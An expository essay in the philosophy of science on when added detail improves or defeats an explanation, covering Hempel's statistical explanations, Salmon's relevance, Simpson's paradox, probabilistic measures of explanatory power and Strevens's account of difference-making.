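# When added detail improves an explanation and when it defeats it

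## What it means for an explanation to be defeated by detail

An explanation tells us why something is so. Philosophers call the fact or pattern being explained the explanandum, and the statements offered to account for it the explanans. If a window broke because a ball hit it, the breaking is the explanandum and the statement about the ball is the explanans. Every explanation leaves a great deal out, and a listener can nearly always ask for more detail. The added detail often helps, but it can also make no difference, obscure the answer, or show that the proposed cause was the wrong one.

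Explanatory goodness is how well an explanation accounts for what it is meant to explain. It is defeasible when we judge an explanation good on the information given but may have to withdraw that judgment when more is added. The phrase "defeasible explanatory goodness", which is not an established term, connects reasoning that further information can overturn with the question of how much an explanation should contain.

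How well a statement explains something is separate from how probable it is. Suppose someone is 90% confident that a ball hit the window and 80% confident that the pane was already cracked, and the two are independent. She should be only 72% confident of both together, yet the pair may explain the breakage better than the ball alone. The philosopher Peter Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, warned against treating every merit of an explanation as an explanatory merit. One explanation may be easier to confirm than another, or easier to translate into modern Greek, without explaining any better.

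### Why this rather than that

According to a well-known story, someone asked Willie Sutton, a bank robber in the 1920s and 1930s, why he robbed banks, and he replied that that was where the money was. The story is apocryphal, as *50 words for snow 7* (2017) points out, but the philosopher Alan Garfinkel made good use of it in *Forms of Explanation* (1981). The questioner wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, for example, corner shops.

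In a question of the form "why this rather than that?", the alternative is called the contrast. Sutton's reply that banks are where the money is explains why he robbed banks rather than corner shops, but not why he robbed banks rather than doing honest work, since the money is there for everybody and most people don't rob banks. *Concreteness and Abstraction in Everyday Explanation*, by Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues, sets this famous reply beside another of Sutton's, that he loved robbing banks and felt more alive while doing it than at any other time, which at least gives a reason for robbing at all.

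Bas van Fraassen, who independently reached a similar account in 1980, treated a why-question as having three parts: the fact, a set of alternatives to it (often called foils), and a relevance relation that rules out answers of the wrong sort. Changing the foils changes which details matter. One can ask why a road accident happened rather than not, or, in an example from Bechlivanidis and colleagues, why it happened at 16:02:34.726 rather than at 16:02:35.123. The exact moment the driver braked may be essential to the second question but irrelevant to the first.

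Contrasts usually come from what the questioner wants to do with the answer. In *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation* (1991), the computer scientist David Leake described a company that went bankrupt through bad management and high local taxes, either of which would have been enough. Both explanations are true, but a politician who hopes to prevent the next bankruptcy can only do something about the taxes, while a shareholder in a low-tax state learns more from hearing about the managers. Leake didn't think listing every cause would settle the matter, because any bankruptcy also depends on competing products, consumer demand, past cash reserves, the bankruptcy laws and many other things. So a comparison between a short explanation and a long one has to hold the contrast fixed. Otherwise the longer one may look worse only because it answers a different question.

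### Defeasible reasoning and defeaters

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the word "defeasible" to philosophy in the late 1940s. He had noticed that even when an agreement meets the standard definition of a contract, exceptional circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, reasoning is defeasible when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, which means its conclusion can be false even if its premises are true.

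The epistemologist John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gave the example of a wall that looks grey. Someone who sees the wall can reasonably conclude that it is grey, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that the wall is white and the light is dim. The premise is still true, because the wall still looks grey. With a deductive argument, nobody can rationally give up the conclusion and keep all the premises. Logicians describe this difference by calling deductive consequence monotonic, meaning that extra premises never remove a conclusion, and defeasible consequence nonmonotonic.

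Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. After seeing many white swans, someone concludes that all swans are white, and then she sees a black one.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop trusting the step from premises to conclusion. Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend then warns that Herbert is incompetent.

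The warning about Herbert gives no reason to think that all swans are white. He may have been right by accident, but his report is no longer evidence. A defeater can itself be defeated. If Herbert's report was the only reason to doubt that all swans are white, the friend's warning restores that conclusion. Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutting defeater works only in combination with a person's beliefs about what her own belief is based on, but Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, defended Pollock against him.

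Both kinds of defeater apply to judgements about explanations. Take the judgement that Socrates died because he drank hemlock. Suppose it turned out that a guard had stabbed him before the poison could act. That would rebut the judgement, although Socrates did drink hemlock and did die. Suppose instead that the physician who blamed the hemlock had never seen the body. That would undercut the judgement, and hemlock might still be the explanation. (Applying the term this way follows Pollock's broad usage, which includes induction and perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that recent work tends to restrict it to inferences from rules with exceptions, and so leaves out inference to the best explanation.)

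### Learning more and saying more

It is easy to confuse two claims about detail. One is that people may withdraw the judgement that E explains P after they learn more. The other is that a longer explanation may be worse than a shorter one although every statement in both is true. A little notation keeps them apart. Let G(E, P | K) stand for how well the explanans E explains the explanandum P, with the contrast fixed, for someone with background information K. Let D be a true detail. Then the claims are that the following can happen:

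- Learning more: G(E, P | K + D) < G(E, P | K)
- Saying more: G(E + D, P | K) < G(E, P | K)

People can learn more without changing the wording of an explanation, or they can say more in the explanation without learning anything new. Hardly anyone would dispute that learning more can defeat an explanation, as the example of the guard with the knife shows. Whether saying more can make an explanation worse is much more contentious.

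The standard example comes from Hilary Putnam. A square peg with one-inch sides fails to go through a round hole one inch across. One explanation is that the peg is square, and another gives the position of every molecule in the peg and around the hole. Putnam thought the short explanation better, and many philosophers have agreed with him. They haven't found any error in the molecular positions, and nobody withdraws the claim that the shape explains the failure.

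Treating the two claims as one leads to bad advice. Someone might take the case of the guard as a warning against long explanations, when the problem was that the explanation left out the stabbing.

The same detail can be pointless in an explanation or necessary to it, depending on what the listener already knows. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, by the philosopher Darren Bradley (2020), gives an example. When we explain Socrates' death by saying that he drank hemlock, it seems pointless to add that he held the cup in his left hand. Now suppose that a deity called Dexter, who loves the right-handed, gives the antidote to anyone who drinks hemlock with the right hand, and that Socrates is known to be right-handed. For a listener who has just learned this, "he drank hemlock" no longer explains the death, because she wants to know why Dexter didn't save him. Once she hears that Socrates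 used his left hand this time, the explanation works again.

### Kinds of detail and what they can do

"More detail" covers several different things. Starting from the explanation that Socrates died because he drank poison, someone could add:

- A further fact about the case, for instance that he had swallowed an antidote beforehand. Facts like this change how probable the death was. Carl Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity, roughly that a statistical explanation must take account of all the relevant information available, is a response to them.
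- An extra claim joined to the explanans, such as that he drank poison and the cup was brown. The result can never be more probable than the original, since P(A and B) ≤ P(A).
- A finer description of the same cause: the poison was hemlock. Philosophers who ask for proportionality want the description of a cause to have neither more nor less detail than its effect depends on.
- More steps of the mechanism. Hemlock contains coniine, coniine blocks the nicotinic receptors that make muscles contract, and the muscles become paralysed.
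- A further argument. Someone works out, from a dose and a body weight that everybody already accepted, that the cup held too little to kill him. This involves no new observation, only new reasoning.

No sharp line separates these cases. The left hand is an idle extra claim until the listener hears about Dexter, when it becomes a further fact that bears on whether Socrates should have survived.

An added detail of any kind can have one of four results. It improves the explanation if the longer version explains the same contrast better, as the steps from coniine to paralysis do for someone who wonders how a drink can kill. It leaves the explanation unchanged if the longer version explains the contrast equally well. Most people think this is true of the detail that the cup was brown. It dilutes the explanation if the longer version still contains the original answer but explains less well as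 a whole. Putnam's side thinks the molecular details have this effect. It reverses the explanation if the judgement that E explains P no longer stands. For example, "He drank poison and had taken an effective antidote" makes the death more puzzling than it was with no explanation.

Dilution and reversal need different remedies. A speaker can fix a diluted explanation by deleting the extra detail, because the shorter explanation was already fine. Leaving out the antidote does not fix a reversed explanation, because the antidote is still a fact about the case, and anyone who knows about it will stay puzzled until some other fact explains the death.

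The kind of detail added does not determine whether it improves an explanation or defeats it. Replacing "poison" with "hemlock" looks like an improvement, but to many people replacing "square" with a list of molecules does not, even though both changes describe a cause more finely.

### Is omission a convenience or a virtue?

Some philosophers start from the view that more relevant information always makes an explanation better, and that people leave things out only for convenience. Others think leaving things out can itself make an explanation better.

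The main idea behind the position that favours more information is Railton's ideal explanatory text. This text would contain everything on which the explanandum depends, and only that: every link in the causal network leading up to it, the mechanisms involved, and derivations of the laws, at every level from fundamental physics upwards. It would be infinite if time had no beginning or were infinitely divisible, so nobody will ever write one. Scientists, he argued, want the ability to produce any part of it on demand.

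Actual explanations succeed to the extent that they give accurate information about the ideal text, so they fall on a continuum. "The muon decayed because it was unstable" is near the bottom, but the listener at least learns that the decay came from a disposition of the particle and not from bombardment by other particles. Explaining a blue lobster by a very rare random mutation ranks higher, because it names the process and gives a rough idea of the probability. The full treatments in physics textbooks are near the top. Railton admitted that he had no worked-out theory of the kind of information involved. He also had to accept that the remark "the ideal text contains more than a hundred words" counts as very slightly explanatory. Speakers omit parts of the ideal text to suit audiences that are short of time, uninterested, or too expert to need them.

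Bradley goes further, arguing that an explanation objectively improves as it comes closer to the ideal text, even if it becomes less useful to the listener. The feeling that a long explanation is worse comes from the ordinary rules of conversation, such as Paul Grice's maxim against giving more information than required. For Bradley, even the detail about Socrates' left hand is an improvement, because a more detailed explanation would succeed in more states of background knowledge. This seems too generous. A listener who believed in Dexter would need to hear about the hand, but that doesn't show that mentioning it improves the explanation for anyone else. And since Bradley holds that anything can explain anything given suitable background knowledge, his measure counts every true addition as an improvement, which goes well beyond Railton's text.

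Garfinkel called extremely concrete explanations "too true to be good" (quoted by Bechlivanidis and colleagues). Michael Strevens similarly proposes starting with everything that influenced the event, then removing or abstracting away whatever made no difference to whether it occurred. On this view, the stripped-down explanation is better, even for a listener with unlimited time.

Contrast gives this position much of its appeal. Bob coughed during a concert and annoyed the conductor, who would have been annoyed whoever had coughed. Naming Bob seems to explain why his cough rather than Alice's annoyed the conductor, which nobody asked. Bradley replies that the detail can be separated from the contrast. "Bob coughed, and Alice did not, rather than the other way round" fails to explain the annoyance, but "Bob coughed rather than nobody coughing" explains it perfectly well and still names Bob.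 This reply shows that naming Bob need not spoil the explanation, but not that it improves the explanation, which Bradley also needs to show.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether added detail dilutes the explanation itself, as Garfinkel and Strevens hold, or the audience's grasp of it, as Railton and Bradley hold. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had a reason to separate explanations from their audiences. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson 1993) reports that he thought a purely pragmatic theory, one built only on the interests and context of the people asking, could not determine which facts are objectively relevant, and that he suggested Railton's ideal text could help fill the gap. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) resists the separation. It compares the usual attitude to that of an astronomer who studies atmospheric distortion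 only to see the stars more clearly, and it criticizes philosophers for being slow to learn from psychologists about how people explain things to one another.

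## How added facts change the probabilities

Salmon wanted to know which facts are objectively relevant to an outcome. The question is hardest when an explanation rests on probabilities, because one further fact about the case can make a likely effect unlikely, which can't happen when the cause guarantees the effect.

### Hempel's patient

Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), held that we explain an event by showing that it was to be expected. In the simplest case, a description of the event follows logically from a general law and some particular facts. For example, all sodium salts turn a Bunsen flame yellow, and the crystal held in the flame was a sodium salt, so the flame turned yellow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* credits Hempel with the most detailed and influential statement of this deductive model. Because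 doctors and geneticists often have only statistical laws, he added a second model, which he called inductive-statistical.

His main example is a patient called John Jones, who had a streptococcal infection, took penicillin and recovered. The explanation goes like this:

- The probability of recovery for people with a streptococcal infection who take penicillin is close to 1.
- Jones had a streptococcal infection and took penicillin.
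- These two statements make it practically certain that Jones recovered.

Hempel used "practically certain" to describe how strongly the premises support the conclusion. He thought that "it is practically certain that Jones recovers" is neither true nor false on its own, because the same recovery may be very likely given one body of evidence and very unlikely given another.

He also required the probability to be fairly close to 1, although he thought any exact minimum, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary. The fact that a fair coin lands heads half the time therefore can't explain why a particular toss landed heads, but it can explain why 10,000 tosses produced between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, since the probability of that is above 0.95.

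Now suppose that Jones was infected with a penicillin-resistant strain, and that few people with that strain recover after taking the drug. Both original premises are still true, but a second argument of the same form, also with true premises, makes it practically certain that Jones did not recover. The same thing happens if Jones was over eighty and had a weak heart.

Hempel called this the ambiguity of statistical explanation and illustrated it with the weather at Stanford. Someone is surprised by a warm and sunny 27 November, and a friend explains that 95% of November days there are warm and sunny. But the day before was cold and rainy, and only 20% of days that follow such a day are warm and sunny. So another good argument gives a probability of 0.8 that the 27th was not warm and sunny. Deductive explanations never have this problem, because true premises can't entail contradictory conclusions.

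This troubled Hempel because it seemed to let scientists explain anything. Whether the weather was good or bad, they could cite a well-established statistic that made it unsurprising.

### Using the narrowest class we know about

Hempel's remedy was the requirement of maximal specificity. Roughly, an explanation of Jones's recovery must use the probability for the narrowest class to which we know Jones belongs. The original explanation is acceptable if we know only that he had the infection and took penicillin, but not once we know that the strain was resistant.

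To state this precisely, let K be everything that scientists accept at the time, and let p(G, F) be the probability that something of kind F is also of kind G. An explanation states that p(G, F) = r and that the case in question is an F. Suppose that K and these premises together imply that the case also belongs to a narrower class F₁ inside F. Then they must also imply that p(G, F₁) = r.

Hempel needed one exception, for probabilities that follow from mathematics alone. We know that Jones recovered, so we know he belongs to the class of treated patients who recovered. The probability of recovery in that class is trivially 1. Without the exception, every statistical explanation of a known event would break the rule.

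An explanation can meet the requirement without stating every known fact. Hempel illustrated this with 10 milligrams of radon, which has a half-life of 3.82 days. After two half-lives, or 7.64 days, it is practically certain that between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams will be left. We can leave out the temperature and air pressure because radioactive decay doesn't depend on them. But suppose someone measured the sample an hour before the 7.64 days were up and found 2.7 milligrams. That reading would be very improbable but possible, and only an extraordinary burst of decay could then bring the amount down to 2.6 in time. Anyone who knows about the measurement can no longer explain the final amount by citing the half-life and starting mass, although both figures are still correct.

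Hempel offered a short proof that two rival explanations can't both meet the requirement. Suppose one argument gives recovery a probability r₁ and another gives non-recovery a probability r₂, both close to 1. We know that Jones belongs to both reference classes, so he belongs to their overlap. If both arguments meet the requirement, recovery has probability r₁ in the overlap and non-recovery has probability r₂ there. Those two probabilities must add up to 1, which is impossible if each is close to 1.

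The proof had a gap. According to Coffa's *Hempel's Ambiguity* (1974), Richard Grandy showed that the requirement did not guarantee the result, and the proof of the more complicated version Hempel published in 1968 also failed. In that 1968 paper, *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, Hempel also stopped treating the requirement as a rough substitute for the rule that we should use all our evidence, and argued that the two have different rationales.

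### Coffa's objection

Even a valid proof would have covered only what scientists know, and Jones's bacteria might be resistant without anyone knowing. Hempel accepted this and concluded that statistical explanations exist only relative to a state of knowledge, K. A deductive explanation can be true whether or not anyone believes it, but he thought a statistical one could never be true, only acceptable given K.

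Coffa thought this conclusion destroyed the whole model. It makes sense to speak of a well-confirmed deductive explanation because we know what a deductive explanation is and can have evidence that something is one. We could speak of a well-confirmed chair for the same reason. But if there are no true statistical explanations, no evidence can support the claim that something is one. Coffa asked what reason we would then have to say that Hempel's arguments explain anything.

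He also argued that the requirement works only because we know so little. Suppose another Jones is a philosopher from Texas, and that most Texans are millionaires but most philosophers are not. To explain his finances, we must use the narrowest class we know of, Texan philosophers. But perhaps Jones was born just as a Chinese mandarin sneezed, and the proportion of millionaires among Texan philosophers born at such moments is slightly different. If there is always some further property like this, every class is too broad. Learning more could then leave us without any explanation, and God, who "knows too much", would have no statistical explanations at all.

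New knowledge can defeat Hempel's inductive-statistical (I-S) explanations, as it can many reasonable judgements. The trouble is that Hempel can't say the defeated judgement was mistaken. When the laboratory reports a resistant strain, we want to say that penicillin never explained Jones's recovery and that we were wrong to think it did. Hempel can say only that it explained the recovery relative to what we knew before the report, but doesn't relative to what we know now.

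Coffa also found a tension within Hempel's theory. Hempel's proofs don't depend on our knowledge being limited, so they should apply to someone who knows all the truths and nothing else, if such a person is possible. But an explanation that is acceptable given all the truths looks very much like a true statistical explanation, which Hempel said could not exist.

### Salmon's statistical relevance

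Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, rejected Hempel's starting idea that explaining an event means showing it was to be expected. Hempel's model lets us explain someone's recovery from a cold by the vitamin C they took, because almost everyone who takes it recovers within a week, even though almost everyone recovers within a week anyway. The deductive model has the same fault, since it lets a magic spell explain why hexed salt dissolves. On Salmon's view, what matters is whether the factor changes the probability, not whether the probability is high.

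His definition is short. Within a class A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if and only if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

Salmon called a class homogeneous for an outcome if no statistically relevant factor divides it further. The factor has to be one we could apply without first checking which members had the outcome, for the same reason that Hempel needed his exception. To find the probability for a single case, Salmon would use the broadest homogeneous class that contains that case.

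A man's age, sex, health and job are all relevant to the probability that he will be alive in ten years, particularly if he is a 42-year-old steeplejack with advanced lung cancer. His eye colour and car registration number are irrelevant. Hempel would tolerate a narrower class of blue-eyed steeplejacks with lung cancer, provided the probability was the same, but Salmon prohibited it. An irrelevant division adds nothing and leaves fewer cases from which to estimate the probability.

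To build a full explanation on this model, we start with a broad class, divide it by all the relevant factors into homogeneous cells, give the probability of the outcome in each cell, and identify the cell our case is in. This changes the argument over Jones's infection, because the class of patients treated with penicillin was not really homogeneous. Before anyone knew about resistant strains, it was only "epistemically homogeneous", Salmon's term for homogeneous as far as people knew, so an explanation that treated it as really homogeneous was mistaken.

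Whether any class is really homogeneous depends on the world. Salmon thought that some are, such as the atoms in a radioactive sample, where nothing distinguishes in advance the atoms that will decay within the hour from the rest. That would answer Coffa's worry in the case of radon. It is far less clear that Texan philosophers or hospital patients ever form a homogeneous class, and in medicine and the social sciences we may never have more than epistemic homogeneity.

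Salmon's model can also explain improbable events. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss Michael Scriven's example of paresis, which develops only in people who have had syphilis for a long time, and only in a small number of them. Hempel's model can't explain a patient's paresis by his syphilis, because the probability of paresis is too low even among people with syphilis. In Salmon's model the syphilis is relevant because it raises the probability of paresis from zero.

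The drawback of Salmon's definition is that the "≠" sign makes a factor relevant whether it raises or lowers the probability. Suppose that 95% of treated patients recover, but only 10% of those with the resistant strain do, and that Jones has the resistant strain and recovers. The resistance greatly lowers the probability of recovery, so on Salmon's model it belongs in the explanation, even though most people would say that Jones recovered despite it.

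Salmon knew that his model had this consequence. He described a rise in probability as a pleasant by-product of explanation and denied that explanations are arguments. A premise that makes the conclusion less likely would be out of place in an argument, but a list of everything that bears on recovery should include the factors that make recovery less likely. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Salmon reports that Coffa drew a similar contrast between the two models in 1977.

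This defence works for the question "how does recovery depend on the patient's condition?" but much less well for "why did Jones recover rather than not?" The resistant strain makes Jones's recovery more puzzling, just as an antidote taken before the hemlock would have made Socrates' death more puzzling. Someone who asks the second question will want to know what saved Jones despite the strain.

### When an added fact reverses a comparison

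Taking a relevant factor into account can also reverse the order of two treatments. In 1986 C. R. Charig and colleagues published success rates in the *British Medical Journal* for ways of removing kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon takes the stone out through a small puncture in the back, succeeded in 83%. But the order reverses when we separate the small stones, under two centimetres across, from the large ones.

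| | Open surgery | Puncture method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better with small stones and better with large stones, yet worse overall. Statisticians call a reversal of this kind Simpson's paradox. There is no contradiction in it. The overall success rate of a treatment is a weighted average of its rates in the two groups:

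P(success | treatment) = P(success | treatment, small) × P(small | treatment) + P(success | treatment, large) × P(large | treatment)

About 75% of the patients who had open surgery had large stones, which are harder to treat, so their average success rate is 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73% = 78%. Only 23% of the puncture patients had large stones, so their average is 0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 69% = 83%. If we apply each method's success rates to the same mixture of stones, that of all 700 patients together, the average is 83% for open surgery and 78% for the puncture method.

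So anyone who explained the higher overall rate by saying that the puncture method works better has to withdraw the explanation on learning about the stones. The 83% is still correct. It has become something to explain, and a good explanation is that the puncture method was mostly used on easier cases. (The gaps within each group are small enough that chance might account for them, and nobody assigned the patients at random, so I wouldn't choose an operation on the strength of this table.)

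Sometimes the overall figures are a better guide than the more detailed table. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but the rows describe swelling after the operation instead of the size of the stone before it. The puncture method now leaves 270 of 350 patients with little swelling, while open surgery leaves only 87 of 350, and patients with little swelling are more likely to do well. Suppose also that the two groups of patients were alike to begin with. Open surgery still has the better success rate at each level of swelling, but the puncture method is the better treatment, because one of the ways it helps is by preventing swelling. Comparing only patients with equal swelling leaves out that benefit. Here the overall success rates, 83% for the puncture method and 78% for open surgery, show how well the treatments work.

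The probabilities are identical in the two stories, so we have to use the causal order to choose between the tables. Stone size comes before the treatment and influences both the doctor's choice and the outcome, so we should compare patients whose stones are similar in size. Swelling is a result of the treatment, so we shouldn't hold it fixed if we want the treatment's total effect.

Hempel's and Salmon's rules don't distinguish between stone size and swelling, since both are statistically relevant to success and divide the patients into narrower classes with different probabilities. Dividing the patients as finely as possible doesn't solve the problem either, because splitting them again by age could in principle reverse the order again. Halpern and Pearl endorse Pearl's conclusion that no formula built only from the probabilities of the explanation and the explanandum can measure causal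 relevance.

### Adding a claim to the explanans

So far, the added fact has been something we learn about the case. Someone can also add a claim to an explanation that may or may not be true. By the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), the longer explanation can't be more probable than the original, but it can fit the evidence much better.

After a hard frost, the owner of a house thinks there is a 30% chance that a pipe has burst (H). If one has, there is a 20% chance that it was the main supply pipe (D). Considering all bursts together, the cellar ends up flooded (E) in 10% of cases, but if the main pipe bursts the figure is 40%. So we have P(H) = 0.3, P(D | H) = 0.2, P(E | H) = 0.1 and P(E | H and D) = 0.4. Then:

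- P(H and E) = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03
- P(H and D and E) = 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024

The detailed version predicts the flood four times as well as the simple one but is still less probable. People often get cases like this wrong, perhaps because the better fit is so noticeable. Given that some pipe burst, finding the cellar flooded raises the probability that the main pipe burst from 20% to 0.024 / 0.03 = 80%. Even if that probability rose to 100%, the detailed version would only be as probable as the simple one.

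"The main pipe burst" implies "a pipe burst", so the two explanations aren't rivals. The rival of "the main pipe burst" is "some other pipe burst". A burst in some other pipe floods the cellar in only 2.5% of cases, which is why the overall figure is 10%. The joint probability of such a burst and a flood is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.006. Given the flood, a burst in the main pipe is four times as likely as a burst in another pipe. If the owner wants to know where to send the plumber, the more detailed answer is the useful one, and the conjunction rule is no reason to reject it.

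Confusing the two comparisons can lead to strange results. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 1997) describes an example by Judea Pearl, whose early work on computer diagnosis treated the most probable complete description of the world as the best explanation. A man with a certain symptom has an 80% chance of being perfectly healthy and a 20% chance of having a fatal disease. By that standard, the best explanation is that he is healthy. Now suppose we add where he will go on holiday next year if he is healthy, with eight equally likely places. Each combination of good health and a particular holiday has a probability of 10%, so the most probable complete description is now the fatal disease, at 20%. The man's prospects are the same as before, but we have described good health in more detail than the disease.

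### Defining explanatory power

An explanation can fit the evidence better and yet be less probable, so several people have tried to define how good an explanation is in terms of probabilities. An irrelevant extra claim is a useful test of their definitions. Suppose the owner of the flooded house says, "A pipe burst, and the coin I just tossed landed heads."

Peter Gärdenfors proposed one of the best-known definitions in his book *Knowledge in Flux* (1988). His idea was that an explanation relieves surprise. By the time we ask for one, we already know that E happened, so its probability is 1 and nothing can raise it. Gärdenfors therefore went back to the beliefs we would have had without knowing E, but keeping as many of our other beliefs as possible. If P⁻ stands for the probabilities in that earlier state, X explains E when two conditions hold:

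- P⁻(E | X) > P⁻(E), so that X would have made E less surprising.
- We don't already know X.

He measured explanatory power by the difference between the two probabilities, P⁻(E | X) − P⁻(E). What counts as an explanation therefore depends on what the listener already knows. When a Mr. Johansson develops lung cancer, a friend who knows that he worked with asbestos needs to hear that 70% of people who work with it develop the disease, while a doctor who knows the statistic needs to hear about his job.

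Chajewska and Halpern found several faults in this definition. It doesn't penalize irrelevant additions. The coin doesn't alter the probability of the flood, so "a pipe burst and the coin landed heads" has the same explanatory power as "a pipe burst". Worse, the definition allows E to appear in its own explanation as long as something unknown is added. "The cellar flooded and the coin landed heads" makes the flood certain, so it gets the highest possible score. They also thought that the ratio of the two probabilities was a better measure than the difference. Raising a probability from 0.000001 to 0.01 is much more impressive than raising it from 0.500001 to 0.51, but the difference is the same.

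Their main complaint was that Gärdenfors ignored how probable the explanation was to begin with, but they didn't want to judge explanations by probability alone either. Suppose a bag holds 100 coins, of which 99 are biased nine to one towards heads and one is biased nine to one towards tails. A coin is drawn at random, tossed, and lands tails. The coin is still about 92% likely to be one of the 99, yet its bias towards heads would be a very odd explanation of why it landed tails.

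So Chajewska and Halpern kept two scores, the ratio and the probability that X had before anyone observed E. One explanation beats another only if it does at least as well on both scores and better on one. Adding the irrelevant coin toss now makes an explanation worse, because it lowers the probability without improving the ratio. Adding a relevant detail often leaves the longer and shorter versions unranked. In their example, a sheltered patch of lawn is wet in the morning. "It rained and was very windy" accounts for the wet grass better than "it rained" but was less probable beforehand, and they would have a computer show the user both. They considered multiplying the scores, but the product is the probability of the explanation given the evidence, and by the conjunction rule the longer explanation could never score higher. They admitted that their ordering seemed too weak, since it leaves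 so many explanations unranked.

Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger proposed another measure in *The Logic of Explanatory Power* (2011). Like Gärdenfors, they thought of a powerful explanation as one that makes the explanandum less surprising. Their formula is

power = [P(X | E) − P(X | not E)] / [P(X | E) + P(X | not E)].

The score is 1 if X guarantees E, 0 if X and E are independent, and −1 if X rules E out. If we rewrite both terms with Bayes' theorem, the prior probability of X cancels out of the fraction. The score therefore depends only on P(E | X) and P(E), so adding an irrelevant fact to X doesn't change it.

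The table below gives the scores for the flooded cellar, where I have assumed that the overall probability of a flood was 5% beforehand.

| | A pipe burst | The main pipe burst | A pipe burst and the coin landed heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before the flood | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Probability after the flood | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Gärdenfors's difference | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
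| Chajewska and Halpern's ratio | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Schupbach and Sprenger's power | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.36 |

The main pipe scores much higher on all three measures of power, but the vaguer statement has the higher probability in both rows. I think this is the right result, and it supports Railton's advice to keep the different merits of an explanation separate. Power measures how well X would account for the flood if X were true, so we still have to ask whether X is true.

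None of these formulas includes causal information. A falling barometer makes rain much less surprising, so it scores well on all three measures, although it doesn't explain the rain. Chajewska and Halpern dealt with this by requiring that an explanation come before the explanandum in the causal order. This requirement also rules out the flood as an explanation of itself.

Halpern and Pearl built their whole definition on causes. They describe a situation with equations that say how each variable depends on the others, and so what would happen if someone changed one of them. For a person who already knows how these causes work but not everything that happened, X explains E if:

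- she takes E as established;
- X would be enough to cause E in every situation she considers possible in which X is true;
- no part of X would do the same job alone;
- she doesn't yet know whether X is true.

The third condition excludes unnecessary details. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match would be enough to burn it down. "The first arsonist dropped a match and sneezed" fails because the match is enough without the sneeze. But if it takes both matches to burn the forest down, and other causes such as lightning are possible, the second arsonist is a necessary part of the explanation. The definition can distinguish these two additions because the equations specify what the fire depends on.

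In ordinary life we accept explanations that fall short of this standard. Victoria has a tan, and someone explains that she went to the Canary Islands. It might have been cloudy there, in which case she must have got the tan at a tanning salon. If there is a 90% chance that it was sunny, given her trip and her tan, Halpern and Pearl call the trip a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. Adding "and it was sunny" makes the explanation complete. They also revised the measure of explanatory power to count only the situations in which X would be a cause of E, so the barometer scores zero.

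Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation depends heavily on which variables we put into the model. Their example is a television with sound but no picture. Usually the picture tube is to blame, but sometimes the picture disappears for no reason anyone understands. If the model leaves those unknown causes in the background, a missing picture may have no complete explanation. If we add a variable for them, it can have one, even though we have only named the unknown causes. Halpern and Pearl compare this to explaining mysterious events by introducing gods. They also say they have no way to settle the conflict between an explanation's power and its probability.

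The definitions disagree about the owner's coin. Adding it makes no difference for Gärdenfors or for Schupbach and Sprenger, makes the explanation worse for Chajewska and Halpern, and stops it from being an explanation at all for Halpern and Pearl. Suppose the owner then looks at the coin and sees that it landed heads. "A pipe burst and the coin landed heads" is now exactly as probable as "a pipe burst", and Chajewska and Halpern's ordering ranks the two equally, because they objected to the risk that the extra claim was false. If a detail we know to be true can still spoil an explanation, the reason must be something other than lost probability.

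## Details that make no difference to the outcome

In 1965, Henry Kyburg challenged Hempel's deductive model with a mock explanation of why a spoonful of table salt dissolved in water. Someone had cast a dissolving spell on the salt, and all hexed salt dissolves in water. Salmon later added a similar one, in which John Jones did not become pregnant because he regularly took his wife's contraceptive pills, and no man who regularly takes contraceptive pills becomes pregnant.

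Both arguments are valid, every premise is true, and being certain that Jones took the pills would not fix the problem. The spell and the pills are idle because, without them, the salt would still have dissolved and Jones would still not have become pregnant. Neither changes the probability of the outcome, so Salmon's test of statistical relevance excludes both. But probabilities alone can't distinguish a cause from a mere sign, such as a falling barometer before a storm. Several philosophers have therefore tried to identify idle details by asking what the outcome causally depended on.

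### Strevens's procedure

Almost everything has some causal influence on an event. Mars, for example, pulls very slightly on every grain of the salt. If explaining an event means listing its causes, it seems reasonable, as Pendergraft points out, to think that more causal information makes an explanation better. Strevens wanted to separate the influences that made a difference to whether the event occurred from those that only affected it slightly.

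He set out his theory, which he called the kairetic account after a Greek word for a decisive moment, in *Depth* (2008). It starts from a causal model, a set of true statements about laws and conditions that together entail that the event occurred. The steps of the deduction have to match the steps by which the causes produced the event. We then edit the model:

1. Delete any statement that the model can lose while still entailing the event.
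2. Make each remaining statement as abstract as possible without losing the entailment.
3. Stop where a more abstract statement would lump together causes that work in different ways. Strevens calls a model cohesive if it avoids this.

If we remove every detail that an explanation doesn't need in order to entail the outcome, the details that remain are the ones that made a difference. When someone casts a spell on salt and then puts it in water, we can remove the spell at the first step, because the salt, the water and the chemistry already entail that the salt dissolves.

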